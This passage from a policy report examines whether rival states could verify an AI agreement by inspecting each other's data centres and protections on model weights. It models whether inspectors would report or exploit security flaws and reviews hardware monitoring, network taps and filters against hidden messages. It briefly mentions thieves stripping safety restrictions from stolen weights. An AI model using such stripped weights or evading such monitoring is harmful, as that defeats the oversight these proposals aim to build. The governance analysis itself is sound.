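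The other reason is that a third party, such as a criminal group or a state outside the agreement, could steal a model, remove its safety restrictions and use it against either country. A similar fear of theft led the United States to pay for fences, sensors and alarms at Russian nuclear sites from the 1990s. The work continued for about twenty years, even though the two countries had recently been enemies and Russia kept American staff out of many buildings in its weapons complex.

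The comparison is imperfect because the United States had plenty of plutonium and no use for Russia's. A copy of a rival's best model could be extremely valuable, so each state would ideally like the other's weights to be safe from everyone except itself.

Suppose inspectors find a flaw that the host doesn't know about. Their government could report it or keep it for a theft of its own. Let *p* be the chance that such a theft succeeds and *V* the value of the weights to that government. Let *q* be the chance that a third party uses the flaw if it stays open, and *L* the harm this would do to the inspecting state. Finally, let *d* be the chance that the host catches the inspecting state stealing, and *C* the cost of being caught, including the loss of the agreement. Reporting the flaw is the better choice if

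q × L + d × C > p × V

With invented values of 50 per cent for *p* and 100 for *V*, the flaw is worth 50 to the inspecting state. If *q* is 5 per cent and *L* is 200, the danger from third parties adds only 10 to the case for reporting it. If *d* is 20 per cent and *C* is 250, the risk of being caught and losing the agreement adds another 50, which is just enough to make reporting worthwhile.

Intelligence services keep flaws secret for their own use, and they can underestimate the danger. America's National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before its attack tool leaked in 2017. Within weeks, other hackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry program, which disabled hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals.

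The objection is therefore partly right. Both rivals could gain from general protections, such as outflow limits and fewer copies, which work against any attacker. But neither should take the other's approval as proof that its weights are safe, because the other's inspectors might approve a site after finding a weakness they plan to exploit. A state that hosts a rival's inspectors would still need its own auditors.

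The incentives also depend on how far one state is ahead of the other. Neither gains much by stealing the other's models if an agreement holds both to about the same level, but a state that is far behind has much to gain by stealing the leader's weights. Scher and Thiergart add that the United States might not need an agreement if it kept its lead through export controls and very strong protection of its weights. A state that is behind may therefore worry that helping the leader protect its weights would remove the leader's reason to negotiate.

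### Views on feasibility

Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic because they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, if nobody can build a tamper-resistant chip, inspectors can put cameras around existing chips. They believe that with a national government's backing, minimal versions of many methods could be ready in months and more robust ones in a few years. But they call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Access is also a better substitute for technology when inspectors are counting chips than when they are judging how well weights are protected, because in the second case the host fears the access itself.

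*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now. The survey also describes a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who drew up the scale considered its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could therefore start visiting data centres soon, but they couldn't yet carry out the audits needed to catch a state determined to deceive them.

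Some of the technology is already on sale. Cankaya notes that the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to tap and record its network traffic. But no product yet hashes traffic the way the design requires, and nobody has built the fixed-hardware filter it needs against hidden messages. How to install and power the equipment securely is also undecided. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a site with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million.

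Trials are still very small. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, far short of 100,000 chips. The test is well designed, because an independent team will attack the system without showing Lucid its test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad.

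Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technologies would let both countries slow AI development without naive trust. Amodo is developing network taps, so it has a commercial interest in this view. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, more cautiously calls verification possible but not trivial.

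The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to endanger the inspected state. This problem looks severe for weight protection, since a leading state might reject any inspection that would satisfy its rival. Machines that report only an agreed result are meant to avoid this problem, but no state has yet relied on one for AI.

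Other obstacles are mainly political or legal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) suggests that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may block verification before technical limits do. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's paper, objected that the design fails if a state can build data centres its rival doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and called this more a political problem than a technical one. The problem applies to weights as well as chips, because even perfect protection at a declared site doesn't protect another copy at a secret one.

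Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would develop in five phases and carry out trial inspections of data centres only in the last. States would join partly because members could import advanced chips. This could strongly motivate a country that depends on imports, but it would give little reason to join to a leading state that can make or obtain its own chips.

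Rivals have sometimes developed verification methods together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions. Each side took its instruments to the other's test site. The treaty they wanted to verify, signed in 1974, came into force in 1990.
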